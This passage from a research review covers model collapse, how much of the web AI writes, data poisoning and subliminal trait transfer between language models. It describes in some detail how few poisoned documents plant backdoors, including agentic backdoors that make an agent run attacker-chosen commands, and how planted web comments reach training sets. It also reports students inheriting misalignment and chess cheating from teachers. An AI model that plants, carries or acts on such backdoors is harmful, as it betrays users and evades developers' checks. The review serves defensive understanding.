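|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 5.3 | Clusters disperse |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.33 | Some spreading, structure survives |
| 90% | Practically zero | 1.01 | Stable |

The theorem holds only up to constant factors, so the totals are better for comparing shares of fresh data than for predicting the actual error. Even so, adding fresh data has sharply diminishing returns. Raising the share from 10% to 50% removes about three-quarters of the accumulated error, while raising it from 50% to 90% removes only about a quarter of what remains. No fixed share brings the error to zero as long as each generation adds new error.

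In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan worked out where such a loop ends up. They found that the models' output drifts steadily even when every model learns its training data perfectly. A diffusion model normally stops removing noise slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable, which leaves its output a little blurred. The next model learns from the blurred output and blurs it again.

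With a fixed share α of fresh data, the loop settles on a mixture of more and less blurred copies of the real data. A fraction α(1 − α)^k of the mixture has gone through k + 1 rounds of blurring, so the average is 1/α rounds, which is ten when 10% of the data are fresh and two when half are. Fine structure disappears first and broad features last. In the ideal case, stopping later and later in successive generations provably eliminates the compounding of blur. A language model that predicts one token at a time has no such stopping point, so the blurring result doesn't transfer to it directly.

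It also matters which stage gets the human data. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied a step that often comes before training, when a statistician picks the few useful variables out of thousands. They used a dataset with only 71 samples and 4,088 measurements of gene activity, and had a chain of models supply the labels. Three selection methods drifted away from the genes they would have picked using real labels. Even a final model trained on real labels did worse, because the selection step had left out some of the relevant genes.

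Keeping a fixed fraction of real labels limited this damage. Accumulating data prevents it only under certain conditions. If the pooled labels have already caused irrelevant variables to rank above relevant ones, more data of the same kind will confirm the wrong ranking. Filters that choose documents for a language model might fail in a similar way, though Zhang and Chen didn't test that.

Researchers still do not agree on a minimum share of human data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (September 2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. It also cites evidence that adding small, fixed proportions of real data is not enough.

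### The claim that one data point is enough

Press reports in 2026 gave a very different impression. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* said that adding a single human-made data point can prevent model collapse, even if AI generated the rest. King's College London's own announcement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), made the same claim and added that it holds "in all cases".

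The research behind both is *Lost in Retraining* (2025), by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, which Physical Review Letters published in May 2026. It concerns exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the Ising model, a physicist's description of interacting magnets. In each round, the current model generates M data points, m more arrive from an outside source, and the researchers fit the next model to all of them. Standard fitting always ends in collapse when m = 0, but m = 1 can prevent this, however large M is. The "single data point" therefore means one point from the outside source in every round, indefinitely.

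Avoiding collapse in this sense doesn't make the model accurate, either. The model never gets stuck producing the same output, but it could be badly wrong at any given moment. For a bell curve with known variance σ², the paper's formula for long-run fluctuations implies that the estimated mean keeps fluctuating around the true one with variance σ²/(2m), where m is the number of outside points per round. With one outside point per round, the model is about as reliable as an average of two real observations, and adding a billion synthetic points per round wouldn't improve it.

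The paper's claims are also more careful than the announcement's. Jangjoo and colleagues write that how much outside data help depends on the details of the model and the source of the data, and that large neural networks operate in a very different regime. King's College London mentions some evidence from another simple class of models and says that the team still hopes to test larger networks. I don't see much here that developers of language models can rely on yet.

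### Models that train on each other

On the web, models learn from each other's output as well as their own. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. Some sources are stable, meaning they never change, such as a supply of real data or a model that nobody retrains.

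Suppose model A learns only from its own output. Model B learns from A and also from a stable source. Model C learns only from stable sources, and model D learns only from C. Wu and colleagues proved that A and B collapse while C and D do not. B collapses despite its good data because it keeps learning from A's errors, which nothing corrects. D's training data are entirely synthetic, but D does not collapse because the data trace back to a stable source. This fits with how well distillation routinely works.

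The proofs cover linear regression and related statistical methods, and the experiments used two small image collections. The researchers count a model as collapsed only if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of real data. On the web, almost every language model has some path back to human writing, so a fully isolated source like A is more likely to arise inside one company's post-training loop. The result still suggests that developers should ask where each supplier's data came from, as well as how much of the total is human text.

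Letting models learn from each other can also help. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier work by Vu and colleagues, in which every model learns from all the others, suggests that this can improve performance while making the models more alike.

### How much of the web do models write?

The best recent measurement of how much of the web is written with AI comes from the Pew Research Center. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Chavda and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on almost half a million English-language pages from the past five years of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. The share has been rising since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

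The 10% average includes many pages older than ChatGPT. Constantin (2026) reported in *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* that the share is above a third among pages published since ChatGPT's launch. A developer who keeps old crawls is therefore much better off than one who relies on new pages. In the formula from *Strong Model Collapse*, a 10% share gives a floor of 0.01 × c², and a one-third share gives about 0.11 × c², eleven times as high.

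These percentages are only a rough guide to what models learn from. Detectors make mistakes, the sample covers only English, and a page counts the same whether it has fifty words or five thousand. Developers also filter their crawls heavily before training, which could raise or lower the share of AI text, depending on whether the filter favours its polished style.

Nobody appears to have shown that a deployed model has collapsed. The clear cases come from small models that researchers deliberately trained on the output of earlier versions, often under conditions that developers would avoid. Commercial models have kept improving while the AI-written share of the web has grown, which is good evidence against a catastrophic decline so far.

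It is weaker evidence against the loss of rare knowledge and skills, because an average score can rise while they fade. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen. It used a method from educational testing to estimate which skills Llama-3-8B-Instruct had mastered on a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data tended to reinforce the skills the model was already good at and weaken those it had barely learned.

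## How few documents can poison a model?

In model collapse, the damage depends on the share of training data that earlier models generated. Until recently, most research on data poisoning similarly assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, the largest models would be the hardest to poison. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

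In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners published what was then the largest test of this assumption. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every model size tested.

### The 250-document experiment

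The researchers chose a harmless behaviour for the poisoned model, which should write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. They could measure this straight after pretraining, whereas many backdoors that are more dangerous can be measured only after fine-tuning.

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The smallest model was trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

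The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish has a high perplexity because each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. A rise of more than 50 when the trigger was present meant that the text had visibly degraded.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. According to Anthropic's published charts, the final rise with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, it was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

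The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of each corpus gives

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest model,

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest.

The largest model's poison was about 22 times more diluted, but this gave it no protection.

The backdoor also appeared abruptly. In the two largest models, the trigger did almost nothing until they had trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then its effect rose steeply. The smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250. This explains why 100 documents failed, and it means that the backdoor's strength isn't proportional to the number of poisoned documents.

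Souly and colleagues suggest that dilution with clean data matters less than expected because larger models learn more from each example. Another likely reason is that the trigger phrase appeared only in the poisoned documents. Training adjusts a model's response to a phrase mainly when the phrase appears, so billions of tokens of clean text did little to weaken the response the model had learned.

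### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining with between 0.1% and 5% of the examples poisoned. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than their share of the data. Each poisoned example was less effective when many appeared in the same training step, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

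A Pythia model with this backdoor scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks, so a developer checking general ability would not have noticed the backdoor.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the total number of examples and k the number of poisoned ones:

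success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k).

To find how many poisoned examples a success rate s requires, we can take logarithms twice and solve for k:

k = [ln(ln n) − ln(ln(0.86/s))] / 0.151.

The formula depends on the dataset size n only through ln(ln n), which grows extremely slowly. Raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises ln n from 6.9 to 11.5, so k rises by ln(11.5/6.9)/0.151, or about 3.4. An attacker would therefore need only three or four more poisoned examples for a dataset a hundred times larger. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same range, so this one is a summary of their results rather than a law. In a separate test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced the switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

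Clean data did weaken a backdoor when it came after the poison. The researchers trained poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 more steps on clean data, and the language switch slowly became less reliable. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though all the models started with success rates near 100%. They drew no general rule because they had only three mixtures to compare. In the Llama experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

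### Does counting still work in other experiments?

Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison today's largest models. Their 420,000 tokens would make up 0.0000028% of Llama 3's 15-trillion-token corpus, a share nearly 60 times smaller than any in the experiment. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold.

Bowen et al., in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on poisoned data and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly. This suggests that size alone won't protect a model, but the experiments didn't test the effect of diluting poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens. The 2026 follow-ups that poisoned pretraining data used models of at most 4 billion parameters.

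*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) offers an independent check on measuring poison by amount rather than percentage, although the study was designed for another purpose. The researchers pretrained models on text that included biased claims, such as that Boeing is better than Airbus. They then measured how often a model gave a sentence favouring Boeing a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped. They set the poison as a percentage of the text and gave larger models proportionally more text, about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can work out how much poison each model was trained on.

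| Poisoned tokens seen | Model size | Poison as share of corpus | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

Within each pair, the models saw similar amounts of poison and the effect was nearly the same, even though the poisoned share differed tenfold. Other results match less closely. About 600,000 poisoned tokens moved a 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved a 1.3-billion-parameter model by only 11.2. The amount of poison still predicts these results much better than its percentage does. The behaviour tested here was a biased opinion with no trigger.

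A low count matters only if an attacker can get the documents into a corpus. Anthropic argues that this access limits attackers more than the number of documents does. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text left in the comments of public web pages would reach a training set, using simulated comments to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections. Software for extracting text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters of an open data pipeline. Together, these rates imply that an attempt on a given page would succeed about 0.13% of the time. An attacker who needed 250 documents would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automation. The estimate applies to one open pipeline, and commercial developers may filter differently.

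### More harmful behaviour and realistic post-training

The 2025 study left open whether a small number of documents could teach a model a more dangerous behaviour than writing gibberish, which is easy to learn. It also left open whether that behaviour would survive the several stages of post-training that an assistant normally goes through before anyone uses it.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both together. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned only the pretraining data, and post-trained the models on clean data using fine-tuning, preference training (in which a model learns to favour the better of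 two answers) and reinforcement learning.

With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the backdoor survived both fine-tuning and preference training. When the trigger was an ordinary string that could occur in a user's own request, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. This rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 91.3% after preference training. In a single attempt, the agent produced the command about half the time. A rare string planted in text given to the agent succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of prompts. Success also rose with model size. The ordinary trigger's success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model and 51.9% in the middle one, although the middle model's results ranged from 24% to 84% between random seeds.

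These results required far more than 250 poisoned documents. In this study, 2,500 made up 0.0005% of the corpus, so 0.1% is about half a million. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500, using the rare string and the largest model. After post-training, the agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. That was a single run, and another with 50,000 documents reached only 0.8%, so chance clearly affects numbers this small.

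The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. Their effect was barely measurable, though, while the gibberish experiment found a strong one. The harder behaviour, the post-training or both could explain the difference, but the experiment can't show which. Because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, it also can't show whether this kind of backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data.

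Other tests of post-training have been more reassuring. Souly and colleagues ran what they call simulated alignment on the models that switched to German, fine-tuning them on German questions with English answers. This reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But these examples trained the models directly against the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does would include the right examples only by luck, and the researchers don't consider this realistic post-training.

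*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied a backdoor planted during fine-tuning in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests made the backdoor's trigger work more than 90% of the time. Later preference training on clean data disabled the backdoor.

Graf and colleagues also found that most of their planted bias disappeared after clean fine-tuning, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest less than 15%. In the largest, a poison share of 0.1% shifted preferences by 19 points before fine-tuning and by 2.6 points after. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, by contrast, became stronger with model size. The two studies used different behaviours, poison and post-training, and it isn't clear which of these explains the contrast. Hu and colleagues suggest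 that their clean training taught the agent to use tools without correcting the rule it had learned about the trigger. Developers can't assume that ordinary post-training will remove a backdoor, but the evidence so far doesn't show that 250 documents can give a finished assistant a dangerous one.

### Why scattered errors behave differently

Critics of training on generated data sometimes use the 250-document result to argue that even a tiny error rate is dangerous. If a model writes 10 million training documents, 250 of them are one in 40,000. If 1% of the documents contain a factual error, 100,000 are faulty, which is 400 times the number that planted a backdoor.

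The 250 documents all taught the same association, while ordinary hallucinations are more scattered, so the comparison doesn't work. One document may give the wrong year for a battle and another may invent a book title. If the 100,000 errors concern 50,000 different subjects, each mistake appears only about twice in the student's training data.

Experiments show that a model can tolerate a lot of random noise scattered through its training data. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, pretrained models the size of the original small GPT-2 on web text mixed with random tokens. When 20% of the data was noise, about 2 billion tokens, prediction loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. That is nearly 5,000 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents contained. Much of the text in those documents was also random, but they were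 effective because the gibberish always followed the same phrase.

Ru and colleagues also found that some harm may not show up in the prediction penalty. Noise concentrated on a narrower range of tokens, which is easier to learn, raised the penalty less than fully random noise did, but it lowered average accuracy from 71.2% to 69.8% in one set of classification tests. The drop in accuracy disappeared with a different classification method.

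For general quality, the percentage of bad data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining data without aiming at any particular behaviour. They found that

relative rise in perplexity on clean text ≈ C × ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model and how long it trains. Ordinary smooth models of learning predict a = 2, which would mean that diluting the corruption tenfold reduces the damage a hundredfold. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and most of the paper tries to explain why. For any positive exponent, though, adding clean data lowers ε and reduces the damage. Adding clean data did not have this effect on the gibberish backdoor.

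### When errors agree

A model can repeat a misconception every time the subject comes up, and such errors resemble poison more closely than scattered mistakes do.

Faulty documents do more harm when they agree with each other. Suppose 40% of the documents on some question give the right answer, and the other 60% are spread evenly over 20 wrong answers, so that each wrong answer appears in 3% of documents. A student that copies these frequencies and gives its most probable answer will be right. If all the faulty documents gave the same wrong answer, that answer would appear in 60% of documents, and the student would give it instead.

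Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models do anything beyond copying frequencies. The training data contained mathematical problems, each with one correct solution and one incorrect solution. Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could produce and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions].

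A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% when the errors were random, so it mildly favoured the truth. It scored 49%, showing no preference, when the errors all followed one false rule. Models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters scored 55% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with one false rule.

The difference also appeared when models wrote their own solutions. The 86-million-parameter model solved 53% of 500 test problems after training with random errors and 36% after training with consistent ones. Even when random errors outnumbered correct solutions by four to one, the correct solution received 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

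The preference for truth was small, and on the main dataset it was absent in models below 86 million parameters. In an exception that Krestnikov could not explain, the correct solution kept an advantage over one type of consistent error. The models were small and trained on artificial problems, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

The same experiments show why the figure of 250 can't be carried over directly to false facts. Unlike a secret trigger, a common falsehood is contradicted by examples in the clean data. The model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the examples followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. So for a disputed fact, the share of documents on that question that get it wrong matters a great deal. Three hundred documents that misdate a famous treaty would compete with many thousands that date it correctly. If the treaty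 is obscure, the same 300 could be most of the student's training data on it.

Generated data make this kind of agreement more likely, because one teacher may write all the documents. If 300 of the 10 million documents mention the obscure treaty and the teacher has the date wrong, nearly all 300 may repeat the mistake. People writing independently would be less likely to make the same error, unless it was a popular misconception. A habit such as leaving out a security check when writing code could spread in the same way. No experiment has established how many such documents it takes for a student to learn the error or habit, and whether a student also picks up a teacher's hidden backdoor is a separate question.

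Spot checks are a poor way to find a fault this rare. If 250 of 10 million documents are faulty, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has a 2.5% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 120,000, and would still need to recognise the faulty document.

Having a model paraphrase the text doesn't reliably remove consistent errors either. Graf and colleagues tested paraphrasing on several kinds of poison. It removed gibberish of the sort used in the 250-document study, since a model asked for a clean paraphrase drops the nonsense, but it preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

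## Can a trait or backdoor pass to the next model through generated data?

The harmful documents in the poisoning experiments contained something a reader could notice, such as a trigger phrase followed by gibberish or a false claim about Boeing. But in 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from generated data that have no visible connection to the trait. They named this subliminal learning. Nature published their study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

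### The owl experiment

The best-known version has four steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before any conversation, telling it that it loves owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of numbers.
3. A program throws away every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining lists. They then ask it in many different ways to name its favourite animal.

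According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through math problems, but it varied a lot between animals and models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Cloud's team found the effect for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.

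*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can change a student model's favourite animal even when the teacher had no preference. Careful studies therefore include a control student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

Cloud and colleagues also tested teachers fine-tuned to behave in broadly misaligned ways. This time they removed numbers with negative associations as well, and the students still became misaligned. A faulty model could therefore generate training data that get through a content inspection and still pass the fault to the next model.

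The trait did not pass when the teacher and student were made from different base models. For example, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher did not give a Qwen student a preference for owls. So the numbers can't be a code for "owl" that works on every model.

### What the student picks up from the numbers

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. A system prompt about cats shifts these values in a consistent direction. The shift makes the model favour cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers ends up with a similar shift, so it favours cats too.

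To test this, Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, which eliminated nearly all of the effect. They also measured how well the shift for each of 16 animals changed an untrained model's answers. Four of the shifts did nothing, and those four preferences did not pass to a student. The explanation also fits the failure of preferences to pass between different base models, because the same preference would have different side effects on the numbers in a model with different internals.

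It's less clear which features of the number lists matter. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the replies, transfer fell sharply, which suggests that their order matters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got a different result with Pythia-160M, a small research model. They replaced every number with a random one, preserving only how often each of the teacher's numbers appeared. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, compared with 5% to 36% in four versions of another model, OLMo-1B.

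### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that when teacher and student share a starting point, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about, so some transfer is to be expected.

The physicists Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters, and suppose that training on owls moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on number prompts change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one step to reduce the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's. With step size η, this gives

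student's step = η × JᵀJΔ.

Multiplying this step by the teacher's own movement shows whether the two point the same way:

Δ · (student's step) = η × ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η × ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step points at least partly towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction. If Δ was a small step that reduced a penalty for not preferring owls, then to a first approximation the student's step can't increase that penalty. This holds even if the prompts don't mention owls.

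An invented model with two parameters, u and v, illustrates this. Both start at 0, the preference for owls equals u, and the model's output on number prompts equals u + 2v. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its u to 1, so its number output also rises to 1. Training the student on the teacher's numbers changes each parameter in proportion to its influence on the number output, giving u = 0.2 and v = 0.4. The student's number output now matches the teacher's, since 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1, and the student has a fifth of the teacher's preference for owls.

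In a different model, the number output might equal −u + 2v. Training a student built on that model to match the same numbers would move it to u = −0.2 and v = 0.4, which would slightly reduce its preference for owls.

The theorem covers only one small step, and real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines the whole process in a small image network. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten of its outputs, and had three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The student had the same starting parameters as the teacher and learned to copy only the spare outputs, using images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

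At 78% of the training steps, copying the spare outputs also pushed the student slightly towards recognising digits, and these small pushes added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed them from every step, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10%, although it copied the spare outputs just as well.

A shared starting point doesn't guarantee that a trait will pass, because ‖JΔ‖² can be zero or nearly zero. Zhang and Chen trained teacher image networks to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to copy only the teachers' answers about digits. Students with one simple design picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, while students with a design more typical of image recognition picked up almost none.

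Successive versions of one model family are the worrying case because they often meet the theorem's main condition. A developer can post-train the same pretrained model several times, so that each version starts from identical parameters, and use one version to write training examples for the next. Kitkana and Arora note that developers also start students from parameters derived from the teacher's because this often makes distillation work better. Doing so may also help the student acquire the teacher's faults.

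### How much passes between different models?

Later work has weakened the claim that teacher and student must share a base model. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students on number lists, varying what each student had in common with its teacher. They counted how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal. The table gives their results for Pythia models. In it, "starting parameters" are the random values a model has before pretraining.

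| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size (160 million and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
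| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer exceeds chance in every row, but it is usually far weaker when the models differ. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, and a developer would probably notice that damage. Pretraining a new model from random parameters should therefore remove much, but not all, of the risk from this kind of data.

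The protection was weaker when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry much more information than the text it writes. In this set-up, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs that Tang and colleagues tested. Students made from the same model as their teacher did not consistently pick up more of the preference. Part of the reason is that the training data included the probability the teacher gave to animal words, even in text about something else. A developer needs access to the teacher's full probabilities to train this way, so the teacher will usually be one of its own models or an open one.

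Earlier studies cited by Tang and colleagues found that some poisoning also crosses model families and survives data filtering.

### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Most experiments on open models fine-tuned the student with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction. For a matrix of parameters W₀, the corrected matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA,

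where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. The number r, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can use. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-8 correction has about 66,000 adjustable numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of restricting fine-tuning to low-rank updates. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It faded at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models. If this held generally, a developer could avoid the problem by paying for full fine-tuning.

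In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced the pattern across ranks to Nief and colleagues' use of the same learning rate for every rank. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose.

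Feng and colleagues confirmed that full fine-tuning transferred almost nothing from a modest amount of data. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a rank-1 student. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a set of 10,000 lists 40 times affected the higher-rank students much less than adding new lists did. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small dataset, whereas adopting the teacher's bias is a simpler way to fit a large one.

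Two other results also count against the objection. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and the most basic training method, and Kitkana and Arora's digit network didn't use LoRA. I think the evidence shows that the effect doesn't depend on LoRA, though LoRA lets it appear with much less data. It's harder to say how strong the effect would be in commercial training, because Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each case, excluding students whose writing had become incoherent.

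Larger samples slow model collapse, but for subliminal learning, more generated examples from the same teacher mean more transfer.

Nief and colleagues also point out that the trait often appears only when training and testing use the same system prompt, a criticism that has held up better. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its fine-tuning, but in 13% with no system prompt. This makes transmission less reliable, but it also means that a test with a different system prompt could miss a trait.

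### Faithful paraphrases and related traits

Number lists are unusual training data. Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences instead, using a small commercial model, GPT-4.1 nano, as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to love a particular animal and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as software updates, without changing their meaning. Another model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They also removed paraphrases containing words connected with the animal, then trained each student on 10,000 examples.

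Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves. For owls it was 3.6 points, which could have been chance, even though the effect for owls had been large with numbers.

The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase insults to their favourite animals, for instance that dolphins are "vicious bullies". Students still came to prefer dolphins by 18.1 points and eagles by 12.8 points. Neutral paraphrases of the same insults produced no significant change, so the frequent mention of dolphins and eagles doesn't explain the result. A second model checked the paraphrases and flagged fewer than 0.5% as softening or reversing the insult. No person checked them systematically, so slight differences in tone may have gone unnoticed.

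This matters for developers who have a model rewrite web pages before training on them, because a rewrite can keep a page's meaning and still carry a trait from the model that wrote it.

A student may also acquire a different trait from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for one of 30 colours, animals or cities, then measured how much the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers changed. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of 900 combinations of teacher and set-up, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one, and in 56%, an answer from the same group, such as a similar colour, did so.

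The teacher's own trait gained the most in about 25% of cases, compared with about 3% (one in 30) if transfer were random, so transfer isn't random. Still, a developer who tested only for the exact fault known to be in the teacher could miss a related one in the student.

### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. Some kinds of misalignment would be more complicated, such as a secret loyalty that a model reveals only when it can help a particular person or government. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether subliminal learning can pass on complex behaviour, using behaviours that are easier to measure as stand-ins for this kind of misalignment. The teacher and student always shared a base model.

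| What the teacher had learned | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| To predict the outputs of a small random network (share of variation explained) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a simple linear formula |
| To count letters in a text (accuracy) | 95% | 60% | 27% for the original model |
| To answer in French if the prompt contains a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% for prompts without one |
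| To cheat at chess | Nearly all games | 58% | 11% for the original model |

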